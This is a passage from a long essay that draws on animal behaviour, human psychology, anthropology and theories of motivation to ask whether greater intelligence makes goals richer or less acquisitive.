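Humans store food, but wild monkeys and apes hardly ever do. This doesn't seem to be for lack of foresight. *Apes Save Tools for Future Use* (Mulcahy and Call, 2006) found that bonobos and orangutans would keep a tool for as long as 14 hours to get a reward later. Stored food would be of little use to apes, because most live in tropical forests, where fruit rots quickly and some food is available all year, and many sleep in a different place each night. Their failure to store food is therefore not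 good evidence that they are less acquisitive.

Storing food is most useful where it is plentiful in one season and scarce in the next, where it keeps well, and where the animal can hide or guard it. Pravosudov and Clayton (2002) tested the effect of harsh winters by comparing black-capped chickadees from Alaska and Colorado under the same laboratory conditions. The Alaskan birds stored more food, were better at finding it again, and had a larger hippocampus, a brain region involved in remembering places. Hard winters therefore seem to favour both storing food and the memory it requires, so the link between the two need not mean that better memory makes chickadees greedier.

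Animals can hoard food as an end in itself or to have something to eat later. Laboratory hamsters carry food to their nests even when they have as much as they can eat, which looks like an acquisitive drive. After going without food, Siberian hamsters eat little more than usual but store much more.

Western scrub jays may store food where they expect to need it. In *Planning for the Future by Western Scrub-Jays*, Raby and colleagues (2007) taught jays that they would get breakfast in one compartment and none in another. When the birds unexpectedly received nuts one evening, they hid more of them in the compartment without breakfast. They may have been planning for the morning, or they may just have associated that compartment with hunger. If they were planning, intelligence helped them choose where to hoard but didn't make them want to hoard less.

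### Customs with no evident use

Biologists can usually explain why animals fight wars or store food by what they gain from it. Some habits that animals learn from one another have no known benefit, and these habits are among the best evidence that clever animals can acquire new motives.

On Jicarón Island, off Panama, camera traps recorded young male capuchin monkeys carrying infant howler monkeys on their backs. *Rise and Spread of a Social Tradition of Interspecies Abduction* (Goldsborough et al., 2025) reports at least 11 infants and five carriers over about 15 months. A capuchin the researchers named Joker started the behavior, and the other four took it up months later. The capuchins kept some infants for days. They did not eat the infants and seldom played with them. At least four infants died, probably because the capuchins had no milk for them.

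Joker may have begun from a misplaced urge to care for an infant. Young primates of many species like to touch and carry infants, as the bonobo siblings did with the infant from the neighbouring community. This explains the other capuchins less well, since they all started after Joker and behaved in the same odd way. Goldsborough and colleagues suspect boredom. The island has no large predators on land and few competitors, so the capuchins have time to spare, which is also when surplus resource theory predicts that animals will play. These capuchins also use stone tools, so the custom appeared among monkeys that were already inventive. The custom was a disaster for the howlers even though the capuchins gained nothing from it, which shows that a new motive can do great harm without being acquisitive.

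A more harmless fashion appeared at the Chimfunshi sanctuary in Zambia, where a chimpanzee named Julie began wearing a blade of grass in her ear. *A Group-Specific Arbitrary Tradition in Chimpanzees* (van Leeuwen, Cronin and Haun, 2014) reports that eight of the 12 chimpanzees in her group did the same, and that the habit continued after she died. In three other groups at the sanctuary, the researchers saw only one chimpanzee do it, and only once.

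In 2025, van Leeuwen and colleagues described a second group at Chimfunshi in which five of eight chimpanzees wore grass in their ears and six put it in their rectums. An itch probably doesn't explain this, since it would have to affect most of one group and almost none of their neighbours. The chimpanzees may have got the idea from their keepers, some of whom cleaned their own ears with grass or matchsticks. Copying a companion might also strengthen a friendship, which would give the custom a social use.

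These chimpanzees live in a sanctuary, with regular meals and no hostile neighbours. The Ngogo chimpanzees belong to the same species, so animals capable of pointless fashions can evidently also kill for territory. Researchers may also notice such customs more easily in apes because they know so many apes individually.

Killer whales sometimes offer food to people. Towers, Visser and Prigollini (2025), in *Testing the Waters*, collected 34 cases from two decades in which a wild killer whale approached people and dropped prey, or part of it, in front of them. The people were on boats in 21 cases, in the water in 11 and on shore in two. In all but one case the whale waited to see what would happen, and in seven it tried again after the person refused or ignored the offer.

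These whales had no apparatus to misunderstand, unlike the apes and fish in the experiments on helping, but it is still hard to tell what they wanted. Killer whales share prey with one another, so they may have been extending a friendly habit to people, or they may have been playing or finding out what people do. They probably gave up little, since a successful hunter often has more than it can eat. Killer whales also take food from people where fish are worth more to them, and in several parts of the world they strip the catch from longlines.

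## Evidence from humans

Psychologists can ask people what they want, which they can't do with other animals, and can also test their intelligence directly. If intelligence changes goals, more intelligent people should want different things from less intelligent people. Comparing human societies is a useful check, because their members all have the same kind of brain, so intelligence can hardly explain why some societies accumulate wealth and others don't. Humans as a species can also be compared with chimpanzees, elephants and crows.

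### Intelligence, personality and values

*Intelligence-Personality Relations* (Stanek and Ones, 2023), the largest analysis of how intelligence relates to personality, pooled results from hundreds of studies. It reports correlations, which run from −1 to 1, corrected for measurement error. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation in one trait that goes with variation in the other, so a correlation of .10 accounts for 1% and one of .40 for 16%.

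| Trait | Correlation with general mental ability | People |
|---|---|---|
| Interest in ideas | .40 | 27,990 |
| Openness to experience (overall) | .26 | 280,446 |
| Curiosity | .17 | 9,400 |
| Interest in art and beauty | .06 | 13,060 |
| Seeking variety | .04 | 26,897 |
| Agreeableness (overall) | −.01 | 329,621 |
| Dominance | .11 | 418,630 |
| Ambition | .06 | 46,473 |
| Machiavellianism | .01 | 3,247 |
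| Modesty | −.13 | 18,561 |

Intelligent people are a good deal more interested in ideas, by the convention in Stanek and Ones's book, *Of Anchors & Sails*, which treats a correlation of .10 as small, .20 as medium and .30 as large. *Is There a "Gifted Personality"?* cites earlier meta-analyses that found similar correlations between intelligence and openness, from .25 to .33.

This gives some support to the claim that intelligence makes goals richer, but the correlations with an interest in art and a taste for variety are close to zero. Intelligent people seem to enjoy thinking more than others do, perhaps because they are good at it, but they don't seem to have wider interests overall.

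The table does not support the claim that intelligence makes people less acquisitive. More intelligent people are slightly more dominant, slightly less modest, and no more or less Machiavellian (willing to manipulate others for gain). Machiavellianism does correlate at .20 with scores on tests of fluid ability (solving unfamiliar problems), but that figure comes from only three samples and 1,070 people.

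In the same analysis, the evidence that intelligent people are kinder depends on a single study. Compassion has a correlation of .26 with general mental ability, as high as openness, but almost all of the 357,568 people behind that figure took part in Project Talent, a survey of American high-school students that began in 1960. *Intelligence-Personality Relations Excluding Project Talent* (2023) reports a correlation of −.01 among the remaining 3,021 people in 16 samples. The correlation between dominance and mental ability barely changes, from .11 to .10.

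None of these traits is greed. Psychologists have questionnaires for greed and materialism, but have mostly used them to study income, spending and happiness rather than intelligence. Research on values comes somewhat closer. In *Cognitive Ability and Personal Values* (2024), Anglim and Marty analysed tests that 15,552 Australian adults took when applying for jobs. More intelligent applicants gave more weight to self-direction (independence and creativity), benevolence (helping others) and universalism (understanding and tolerance), and less to security, tradition and conformity. Power, which covers status and control and is the value closest to acquisitiveness, was in neither group.

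Hedrih's *Intelligent individuals tend to value self-directedness and benevolence, study finds* (2024) reports that all these links were weak, and that the ones with self-direction, benevolence and universalism came from crystallized intelligence, the knowledge and skill gained from education and experience. Schooling may therefore explain these three links better than reasoning ability does. Job applicants also have a reason to seem kind and independent, and the more intelligent ones may be better at guessing what an employer wants to hear.

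Other research on morals points the opposite way. Dolan's *People with higher cognitive ability have weaker moral foundations, new study finds* (2025) reports on two studies in which people with higher cognitive ability endorsed every kind of moral value less strongly. This may be compatible with the earlier finding, because researchers usually score the values questionnaire by how each person ranks the values against one another. Someone can agree less strongly than others with every moral statement and still rank kindness above tradition.

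Economic opinions are less direct evidence. In *Do Smarter People Have More Conservative Economic Attitudes?* (2021), Jedinger and Burger pooled 20 samples with 46,426 people and found a correlation of .07 between cognitive ability and conservative economic views (95% interval .02 to .12). This could reflect self-interest, since more able people tend to earn more and so lose more from high taxes, but people also favour free markets for reasons unrelated to their income.

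Upbringing complicates all these comparisons. *What Childhood Leaves Behind* found that, among 24,140 people in the UK, those from disadvantaged childhoods had both lower cognitive ability and less trust in others. Some of the correlation between ability and trust may therefore come from childhood rather than ability.

### Cooperation in repeated games

How people act when money is at stake may be better evidence than what they say about themselves. *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2019), by the economists Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos, reports experiments with 792 participants at the University of Warwick. In the main treatment, participants took a reasoning test and came back two days later to play games for money. The researchers put the high scorers in some sessions and the low scorers in others, without telling them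 why.

The main game was the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 48 points, and if both defect, each gets 25. If only one defects, the defector gets 50 and the cooperator 12. After each round there was a 75% chance that the same pair would play again, so a game lasted four rounds on average.

Suppose a player's partner will cooperate until the player defects, and will then defect for the rest of the game. The average game lasts four rounds, so a player who always cooperates can expect 4 × 48 = 192 points. A player who always defects gets 50 points in the first round, 2 more than by cooperating, but only 25 in each later round. That player can expect 50 + 3 × 25 = 125 points, so always defecting earns 67 fewer points on average.

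Cooperating is risky, though, because the partner may always defect. Against such a partner, a player who first cooperates and then defects scores 13 points less than one who defects throughout. If every partner either reciprocates or always defects, a selfish player should start by cooperating when more than about 16% of partners reciprocate, since 13 ÷ (13 + 67) is about 0.16.

High and low scorers cooperated about equally often at first. As they played more games, cooperation rose to between 80% and 90% in the high-scoring sessions and stayed at about 40% in the low-scoring ones. This difference is far larger than one would expect from any correlation in the personality research, and someone who saw only the later games might conclude that intelligent people are much nicer.

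Proto and colleagues found several signs that they are not. When asked afterwards, high and low scorers were about equally likely to say that they cooperated because it was right or because it made them feel nice. The main difference was that low scorers were more likely to defect after a round in which both players had cooperated. Doing so gained them two points but later lost them many more. High scorers were at least as likely as low scorers to defect after a partner defected.

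The researchers also ran sessions in which the chance of another round was only 50%. Cooperating can still earn a selfish player more in this version, but only if about 38% of partners reciprocate, instead of 16%. Apart from one high-scoring session in which cooperation rose, both groups cooperated at similarly low rates. If intelligent people simply cared more about their partners, they should have kept cooperating more than others did.

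Agreeableness is the personality trait that should reflect a wish to be kind. When Proto and colleagues grouped people by agreeableness instead of intelligence, the more agreeable group cooperated about ten percentage points more often from the first round, and the difference shrank as people gained experience. When people were grouped by intelligence, there was no difference at first and a large one later. A kinder goal should affect behaviour before anyone has learned how the game works, whereas skill takes time to show.

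A later experiment is even harder to explain by kindness. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues told players about each other's intelligence. This reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because more intelligent players were less trusting of partners with lower intelligence. Another game required two players to coordinate, though each preferred a different outcome. In one version of that game, the more intelligent players tried to force the outcome they preferred.

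The best evidence on the other side comes from a 2009 study by Burks and colleagues, which Proto and colleagues cite. It used a trust game that each pair played only once. One player could send money to the other, who could then send some back. More intelligent people sent more at the start and returned more to partners who had been generous. Returning money on the last move brings no further gain, so these people seem to have cared about repaying generosity and not only about their earnings. But they returned less than others did to partners who had sent little, so this looks more like a stronger taste for fairness than general kindness.

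The repeated games therefore mostly show better pursuit of self-interest, though other players benefited too. When Proto and colleagues mixed high and low scorers, cooperation rose among both groups and their earnings converged, so the more intelligent players did not gain at the others' expense. But the benefits depended on the rules and mostly disappeared when future rounds became less likely.

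### Sharing food and inheriting wealth

*Evolutionary Origins of the Endowment Effect* (Apicella, Azevedo and colleagues, 2014) cites fossil evidence that the average human braincase nearly doubled in volume between 1.8 million and 30,000 years ago and has not grown since. Farming began only about 12,000 years ago, so differences in wealth between farming and foraging societies must have some cause other than brain size.

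The Hadza of northern Tanzania are among the last people who live mainly by hunting and gathering. They live in camps of about 30 and move every four to six weeks, when food nearby runs low. They divide the food they bring to camp almost evenly and store none of it. Apicella and colleagues compare this sharing to a tax of nearly 100%. Adults own little besides clothes, bows, arrows and knives, because they have to carry everything they keep.

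The Hadza share partly under pressure, so their sharing does not show that they lack an acquisitive drive. If someone has two knives, people with none will demand the spare. In *Dictators and Ultimatums in an Egalitarian Society of Hunter-Gatherers*, the anthropologist Frank Marlowe (2004) found that Hadza offered rather little when they could divide money anonymously.

Christopher Boehm (1993) made a similar argument about power in *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy*. He argued that small-scale societies stay equal because ordinary members act together against anyone who tries to dominate them, through ridicule, disobedience, desertion and occasionally killing. They would not need to do this if nobody wanted to dominate. On this view, foragers want rank about as much as other people do but live under rules that keep them from gaining it.

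*Intergenerational Wealth Transmission and the Dynamics of Inequality in Small-Scale Societies* (Borgerhoff Mulder et al., 2009) measured how wealth passes from parents to children in 21 populations of four kinds: hunter-gatherers, horticulturalists (who grow crops in small gardens without ploughs), herders and farmers. It counted social connections, material wealth such as land and livestock, and bodily wealth such as strength and skill. It weighted each form of wealth by how much it mattered to a household's well-being in that population.

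| Way of life | Transmission from parents to children | Inequality (Gini coefficient) |
|---|---|---|
| Hunter-gatherers | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Horticulturalists | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Herders | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Farmers | 0.36 | 0.48 |

A transmission figure of 0.43 means that a child whose parents are 10% richer than average can expect to be about 4.3% richer than average. The Gini coefficient is zero if every household has the same wealth and close to one if a single household has nearly all of it.

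The most informative group is the horticulturalists, who grow their own food, yet whose wealth is about as equal as that of hunter-gatherers and passes to children no more strongly. Their garden land is usually plentiful, so a family gains little by claiming more than it can work. Herds and ploughed fields are scarce, and owners can defend them and leave them to their children. Inequality therefore seems to depend less on whether people farm than on whether they have something worth owning and inheriting.

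Some foragers did accumulate property, and they support the same conclusion. On the Pacific coast of North America, peoples such as the Tlingit and Kwakwaka'wakw caught salmon in huge seasonal runs and dried it for the winter. They had hereditary nobles, slaves and privately owned fishing sites, although they had no crops and no domestic animals except dogs. Seasonal food that keeps well favours hoarding in other animals too.

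These comparisons measure what people own and pass on, not how much they want. A Hadza hunter may want a second knife as badly as a herder wants a second cow. But the comparisons do show that people with the same kind of brain can accumulate very different amounts, depending on storage, property and the pressure to share.

### Attachment to possessions among the Hadza

Apicella and colleagues came closer to measuring a motive by testing the endowment effect, the tendency to value a thing more because one owns it. In an earlier experiment, people who received either a mug or a chocolate bar could swap it for the other. About 90% kept what they had, although people who chose freely between the two were evenly divided.

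Apicella and colleagues gave each of 91 Hadza adults one of two similar packets of biscuits, chosen at random, and offered to swap it for the other. They then did the same with lighters. People with no attachment to their possessions should therefore swap about half the time.

The Hadza fell into two groups by location. Safari tourists could reach the camps near the village of Mangola, and traffic there had grown from about one carload a week in the high season of 1995 to between 10 and 20 by 2010, when the experiment took place. The Hadza in these camps sold bows and arrows and bought food in the village. Hadza to the west and southeast of Lake Eyasi rarely saw tourists, because reaching them could take days of off-road driving.

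The isolated Hadza swapped 53% of the time (95% interval 43% to 64%), so they had no detectable endowment effect. Those near Mangola swapped only 25% of the time (95% interval 16% to 34%).

Apicella and colleagues think it unlikely that the result arose because people who were already attached to their possessions moved to Mangola. Nearly all the attached people would have had to move, and only 3.8% of social ties in an earlier survey linked the camps near Mangola with those west of the lake. Distance from the village also made no difference among isolated camps, although people living closer could have moved more easily. The result did not depend on whether people held the item before deciding or which kind of item they had.

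The experiment compares only eight camps, three near Mangola and five elsewhere, so some other local difference could explain part of the gap. Apicella and colleagues also cannot say which part of the contact mattered, since people near Mangola had traded, earned money, seen new goods and watched tourists deal with one another.

The experiment shows that a motive connected with property can vary greatly among people who share ancestry, language and most of their customs. It does not show that the Hadza near Mangola wanted more things, since someone who refuses to swap one lighter for another has one lighter either way. Some experiments have also found the effect in capuchin monkeys and chimpanzees, though others with great apes have not.

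### How much the species takes

Researchers can estimate how much humans take in total by measuring the share of the world's plant growth that people use. Ecologists call this growth net primary production, which is what plants produce by photosynthesis minus what they use themselves. Humans take some of it by harvesting or burning plants, and prevent some by replacing natural vegetation with less productive land, such as poor pasture or car parks.

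*Global Human Appropriation of Net Primary Production Doubled in the 20th Century* (Krausmann et al., 2013) estimated that humans appropriated 13% of potential plant growth on land in 1910 and 25% in 2005. Richardson and colleagues (2023), in a paper on planetary boundaries, put the figure at about 30% in 2020. Their estimate is higher partly because they compared human appropriation with plant growth before the industrial era, which was lower than potential growth today.

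The total rose from 6.9 billion tonnes of carbon a year in 1910 to 14.8 billion in 2005. The population grew faster, from about 1.75 billion to 6.5 billion, so the amount per person fell from roughly 3.9 tonnes to 2.3. Krausmann and colleagues attribute most of this gain in efficiency to higher crop yields. But people did not become less acquisitive. Farmers got higher yields partly by using fossil fuels and fertiliser, and the average person used more than twice as much energy in 2005 as in 1910.

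Humans also resemble the invented species B, which spends a smaller share of its effort on resources but takes more. Kraft, Venkataraman and colleagues (2021), in *The Energetics of Uniquely Human Subsistence Strategies*, compared Hadza foragers and Bolivia's Tsimane farmers with other great apes. The humans spent less time getting food, but they worked harder at it and got much more food per hour. That leaves time for talk, music, teaching and rest.

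Humans probably have more varied motives than any other species. People devote their lives to prayer, mathematics, football, opera and racing pigeons, and some take vows of poverty. Many of these pursuits use resources even when the people who follow them don't want to own more. An opera, for example, needs a theatre, an orchestra and an audience that travels to hear it. Rich goals can therefore increase the total resources people take, even without an acquisitive drive, because they give people more uses for those resources.

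### Falling birth rates

The Ngogo chimpanzees had more surviving young after they gained land, but people have recently had fewer children as they have grown richer. According to United Nations estimates, women worldwide had an average of about five children in the 1960s, 3.3 in 1990 and 2.25 in 2024. In South Korea the average fell to 0.72 in 2023. Most of the decline happened while incomes, food supplies and children's chances of survival were improving.

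Richer countries tend to have lower birth rates, but within a country, richer people can have more children. Kolk (2023) found that Swedish men with higher lifetime incomes had more children than poorer men. The difference between rich and poor countries therefore does not mean that a person who gets a pay rise will want a smaller family. Education, contraception, housing costs and women's opportunities at work also change as countries grow richer.

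Having fewer children might still lead to more descendants in the long run if each child got a better start. Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012) tested this with records of about 14,000 Swedes born between 1915 and 1929 and all their descendants. People from smaller families did better at school and earned more, and so did their descendants, but they did not have more descendants. Having few children seems to have raised a family's status and income but reduced its reproduction.

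This is strong evidence that reproduction is not people's overriding goal, even though natural selection shaped their motives, but it is weak evidence that they have become less acquisitive. A couple may have one child instead of four because they want a bigger house. *Greed: What Is It Good For?* (Hoyer, Zeelenberg and Breugelmans, 2022), a survey of 2,367 Dutch people, found that greedier people had higher household incomes and fewer children.

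Lower birth rates will eventually reduce total consumption if they shrink the population faster than consumption per person grows. The United Nations projects that the world's population will keep growing until the 2080s, so any such reduction is decades away.

### Why one species cannot establish a trend

Humans are the most intelligent species, have very rich goals, and take an enormous amount of resources in total. But they are only one case in a phylogenetic comparison, so they can't show on their own that either richness or total take increases with intelligence. The method of independent contrasts would use humans for a single difference, between them and their closest relatives, the chimpanzees and bonobos. That difference is so large that it could strongly affect the result, which is a reason to repeat the analysis without humans and see whether the trend remains.

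The difference between human and chimpanzee goals has many possible causes. Humans have larger brains, but they also have language, skilful hands, cooking, shared childcare and customs that build up over thousands of years. All of these could affect both what people want and how much they take. No other species has a brain like ours without these other traits, so we can't isolate the brain's effect by comparing species.

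The timing of the growth in human resource use is also hard to explain by intelligence alone. People 20,000 years ago had brains as large as ours, but there were only a few million of them, and they used a tiny fraction of the world's plant growth. Their hunting may already have been helping to drive mammoths and other large animals to extinction, but most of the growth in resource use came later, with farming, trade and fossil fuels. Intelligence was probably necessary for humans to develop these as they did, though leafcutter ants, whose brains are smaller than a grain of sand, also farm by growing fungus on cut leaves.

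## Theories of why goals multiply as minds grow

Comparing humans with other apes cannot isolate the effect of intelligence on goals. Another approach is to ask how a new motive could arise and whether greater intelligence would contribute. Psychologists, biologists, philosophers and AI researchers have proposed several mechanisms. Some imply that a more intelligent animal will want more kinds of things, while others imply only that it will get better at pursuing what it already wants.

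### Layers of stand-ins for natural selection

Heylighen builds on the psychologist Donald Campbell's idea of a "vicarious selector", a mechanism inside an organism that does some of natural selection's work in advance. For example, natural selection would eventually remove animals that eat poisonous berries, but an animal that dislikes bitter tastes spits the berries out and survives.

Taste stands in for poisoning, though imperfectly. Some poisonous fruit is sweet, but animals whose tastes often mislead them leave fewer young. Pain stands in for injury, because an animal that pulls back at the first prick of a thorn avoids a deeper wound. Foresight in turn stands in for pain, because an animal that can imagine walking into a thorn bush can go around it without being pricked.

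New layers do not replace old ones, so a person who plans a route around thorn bushes still feels pain and dislikes bitterness. Heylighen argues that an organism never adds these signals up into a single score. The signals concern different problems over different timescales, so they can conflict, and people resolve some of these conflicts by conscious thought.

These three steps add two kinds of goal. Avoiding bitterness and avoiding pain are final goals, because the animal avoids both for their own sake. It avoids the thorn bush only because the thorns would hurt, so that goal is instrumental. An animal with more foresight could have thousands of new instrumental goals and no new final ones. When Heylighen says that values grow more complex with intelligence, he mostly means that organisms can distinguish "an ever-wider range of conditions relevant to fitness", which an animal could do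 with the same final goals as its ancestors. He also lists mechanisms for curiosity and attachment, which look more like separate motives, but he does not compare the number of motives in different species.

The theory also gives no reason to expect intelligent animals to be less acquisitive. Heylighen argues that competition gave organisms a drive to acquire as many resources as possible and keep rivals from getting them. He traces pecking orders and the human pursuit of wealth, power and status to this competition. If evolution adds new layers without removing old ones, the most intelligent species should still have that drive.

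### From drives to preferences

The philosopher Kim Sterelny gave a different account in *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003). *The Natural History of Desire* (Spurrett 2015) explains it in steps. The simplest control system links one signal to one response, as when a cockroach feels a puff of air and runs. A drive such as thirst signals that the body has left a healthy state. If two drives conflict, a built-in ranking can determine which one the animal acts on.

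Sterelny uses "preference" to mean a representation of a state of the world that the animal wants to bring about. An animal with preferences can rank them, learn new ones and make plans to satisfy them. Sterelny thinks that humans have preferences, as their extinct relatives did, and that perhaps a few other species do too. He also thinks that simpler processes still control much of what people do.

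Preferences let an animal respond to needs its ancestors never had. People can want a pension, for example, though their early ancestors never needed one. But most people want a pension for the food, housing and security it will buy, and the desire would make their goals richer only if they wanted a pension for its own sake.

It is unclear whether preferences would increase the number of motives. In his summary, Spurrett says in one place that preferences let an animal manage with fewer motivational states, and in another that drives do. He also complains that Sterelny hardly defends the claim. In *The benefits of rule following* (2013), the philosopher Armin Schulz argues that an animal with explicit desires does not have to memorise a separate response to each situation. Suppose an animal has five needs and meets 20 kinds of situation. It might have to store up to 100 responses, whereas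 an animal that could work out what to do from what it wanted might need only five desires and some general knowledge. The second animal could behave in far more varied ways while wanting the same five things.

Papineau (2004), in *Friendly Thoughts on the Evolution of Cognition*, doubts that there is a sharp line between drives and preferences. An animal that regularly passes a landmark on its way to food comes to value reaching the landmark. It will then learn new behaviour to get there even when no food follows, though the learned value usually fades if the food never returns. Basic associative learning is enough to produce this effect, so an animal may not need much intelligence to acquire a new want.

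Papineau also doubts that preferences can work without feelings. He cites the neurologist Antonio Damasio's patient "Elliott", who had lost much of his ability to react emotionally and could spend half an hour thinking about an everyday choice without making it. If this is typical, reasoning does not replace older sources of motivation and may be unable to produce a decision without them.

Spurrett thinks Sterelny was wrong to focus on planning. A cold animal can shiver, huddle with others or move somewhere warmer, and each option has drawbacks and risks. The animal needs some way to compare them. In *The Descent of Preferences* (2018), Spurrett argues that preferences evolved to represent the expected value of states and actions. On this view, intelligence improves an animal's choices between the things it values but doesn't necessarily add to them. Nor does it necessarily make the animal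 less acquisitive, since an animal that can rank its wants may rank territory first.

### Goals that depart from the genes' interest

Biologists say that something is in a gene's interest if it helps the gene to be copied. In *The Robot's Rebellion* (2004), the psychologist Keith Stanovich argues that genes can keep behaviour on a short or a long leash. A fixed reflex, which is a short leash, works well while the environment stays the same, but genes cannot adjust it to events within an animal's lifetime.

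Engineers face a similar problem with a vehicle on Mars. Radio signals take minutes to arrive, so nobody on Earth can steer it round each rock. The engineers have to give it general aims and let it work out the details. Stanovich argues that natural selection likewise gave flexible animals general goals, such as sex or status, and brains that could find ways to reach them. The more general the goal, the more ways there are to reach it without copying any genes, such as having sex with contraception.

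In *Thou Art Godshatter*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) asks why natural selection did not give humans the single goal of leaving as many copies of their genes as possible. A creature with that goal would not need an appetite to make it eat, because it would know that starving would stop it from reproducing.

Yudkowsky's answer depends on the order in which abilities evolved. Animals were learning from rewards long before any of them could reason about reproduction. They could not work out that sugar eaten in autumn becomes fat, which would get them through the winter to mate in spring, but they could enjoy sweet food. Natural selection therefore attached rewards to many things that tended to go with reproduction, including eating, building nests, scaring off competitors and helping siblings. When our ancestors became able to plan, they planned how to get these rewards. Replacing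 them with one goal would have meant redesigning the brain, and natural selection works by small changes.

In Yudkowsky's account, animals had many separate desires before they became intelligent, and intelligent species inherited them. This gives no reason to expect a clever species to have a larger number of basic desires than a less clever one. It may even suggest that intelligent species would eventually have fewer, because a good enough planner would not need separate desires for food, knowledge and allies if it could work out when each was useful. Yudkowsky speculates that another billion years of natural selection might produce intelligent creatures that cared only about reproduction.

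Both theories fit the fall in human birth rates, since people can pursue comfort, status and affection while having few children. But neither suggests that people will become less acquisitive, because motives that no longer serve reproduction can include acquisitive drives as well as a love of music. People who wanted status only as a means to have children would lose interest in it once they had finished having them, but people who want it for its own sake may go on seeking it for life.

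### The reach of a goal and what it costs

In *The Computational Boundary of a "Self"* (2019), the biologist Michael Levin proposes measuring any mind by the most distant events, in space and time, that it can try to influence. A tick responds to what is next to it and has little memory. A dog remembers a great deal, but nobody can get it to care about what will happen in two weeks or several miles away. People plan decades ahead, and some worry about the eventual death of the sun. Levin calls this boundary a "cognitive light cone", after the diagrams physicists use to show which events can affect one another.

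This measure cannot show that intelligence leads to larger goals, because it uses the size of an agent's goals to measure its intelligence. It also doesn't measure how varied those goals are. An agent that wanted only to fill the galaxy with paperclips would have a huge cone but a single goal, while a child with a much smaller cone might care about drawing, football and a neighbour's cat.

Levin and four co-authors later connected this idea with kindness in *Biology, Buddhism, and AI* (Doctor et al., 2022). They define stress as the gap between how things are and how they would be at their best for the agent, care as concern for reducing stress, and intelligence as the ability to find ways of reducing it. They argue that when an agent makes relieving others' stress one of its main goals, its boundary grows and so does its intelligence. Their model for such an agent is the Bodhisattva, a Buddhist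 figure who vows to seek awakening for the benefit of all beings.

Levin's work on cells suggests that a larger boundary need not make an agent less acquisitive. Healthy cells exchange electrical and chemical signals and maintain organs that outlive them. A cancer cell that has lost this contact multiplies as if the rest of the body were merely its surroundings. Levin says healthy cells are just as selfish as cancer cells but serve a larger self. Serving the larger self protects the body's other cells, but not the animals and plants that the body eats. Similarly, the Ngogo chimpanzees cooperated closely while killing their neighbours.

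Do larger goals need more resources? A simple model helps to answer this. Suppose that an agent wants to keep a number of things in good condition. On average, the effort this takes is

effort = number of things × chance that each goes wrong × cost of putting one right

Suppose a shepherd has 10 sheep, each of which has a 1% chance of falling ill on any day and needs an hour's care if it does. The flock takes 0.1 hours of care a day on average. With 1,000 sheep, it takes 10 hours. A vaccine that prevented nine-tenths of the illness would reduce this to one hour, still ten times what the small flock needed. Intelligence can reduce the resources a large goal requires, but total use may still rise if the goal grows faster than the agent's efficiency.

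Some large goals take few resources to pursue. A person who wants the interior of Antarctica to stay empty has a goal that spans a continent, but needs to do almost nothing to achieve it. Doctor and colleagues also point out that an agent can care about things too far away to affect, in which case using more resources would not help. The resources a goal requires therefore depend less on how far it reaches than on how much the agent has to change or protect.

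Planning further ahead can also raise or lower consumption. A fisher who thinks about the next 20 years may save for a bigger boat, but may also catch less this year so that the fish can breed.

### A larger learning system with old drives

The physicist and AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes divides the brain into two systems in *Two subsystems* (revised 2026), part of an online series on brain-like AI. The learning system makes up more than 90% of the human brain by volume and includes the cortex and cerebellum. Byrnes argues that its output is useless at first and improves with experience. The steering system, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains innate circuits that sense the body's needs, trigger some behaviour directly and send reward signals to the learning system.

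On this view, squirrels and people could have similar learning systems but want different things because their steering systems reward different things. To simplify, a squirrel's brainstem might reward burying nuts and a person's might reward high status. The telencephalon, the forebrain region that contains most of the learning system, makes up 22% of a frog's brain, 45% of a crocodile's, 51% of a chicken's, 77% in certain parrots, 79% in chimpanzees and 87% in humans. Byrnes infers that flexible intelligence requires a much larger learning system.

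If so, intelligence could grow while basic drives stayed the same. The steering system has no concept of debt, so the goal of getting out of debt must come from innate drives combined with learning. Someone who learns more can form more such goals without acquiring new drives. This resembles Sarma and Hay's view of human values as mammalian emotions elaborated by thought and culture. Whether goals multiply with intelligence then depends on whether one counts drives or the specific goals people build from them.

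Byrnes says that both systems have grown much larger and more elaborate in our lineage since its last common ancestor with insects, about 700 million years ago, and he does not claim that drives stayed the same. Another researcher, writing in Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, thinks that evolution probably built many specialised training signals for different parts of the cortex. The volume figures cannot show how many of these signals exist, because a small region can contain many circuits.

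Byrnes also suggests that curiosity may be a cause of intelligence rather than an effect. A beginner doesn't know which information will be useful, so it probably needs an innate drive to explore, whereas an expert can seek information purely as a means to its other goals. If this is right, intelligent species may tend to be curious because learning requires it, even if intelligence itself creates no new motives.

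Social motives seem easier to separate from intelligence. Byrnes describes people who can understand ethics and carry out elaborate plans but have little desire to treat others well. His examples come partly from personal acquaintance, but they fit the finding that agreeableness is almost uncorrelated with mental ability. Acquisitiveness would likewise depend on what the steering system rewards. A squirrel with a better learning system and the same drives should get better at storing nuts.

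### Long lives, parental care and group living

All these theories explain goals by features of the mind. A rival explanation is that long lives, parental care and group living favour both large brains and varied motives. The two could then go together across species even if neither causes the other.

A long life favours a large brain because growing the brain takes energy early in life, while the benefits of learning come later. Veit, in *Comparative Consciousness Research in Ecological Context*, gives the example of a bird with only a 1% chance of living to the age of five. Natural selection would only weakly favour a brain that improved the bird's decisions at that age. If a better brain were worth 10 units of reproductive benefit at age five, its average value to such a bird would be 0.1 units. Adult piping plovers, which are small shorebirds, have a survival rate of 80%. If that is a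 yearly rate, about a third survive another five years, and the same benefit would be worth an average of 3.3 units to them.

The same ways of life also require particular motives. Parents need to want to feed and defend their young. Animals in groups need to want company, and may gain from caring about rank or making up after fights. Well-protected young have time to play.

Comparisons of brain size give this explanation some support. *Large-Brained Mammals Live Longer* (González-Lagos, Sol and Reader, 2010) found that among 493 mammal species, those with larger brains for their body size lived longer. *Allomaternal Care, Life History and Brain Size Evolution in Mammals* (Isler and van Schaik, 2012) compared 445 species and found that those whose mothers got more help with their young tended to have larger brains. The exception was primates, in which help seems to have led to more offspring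 instead.

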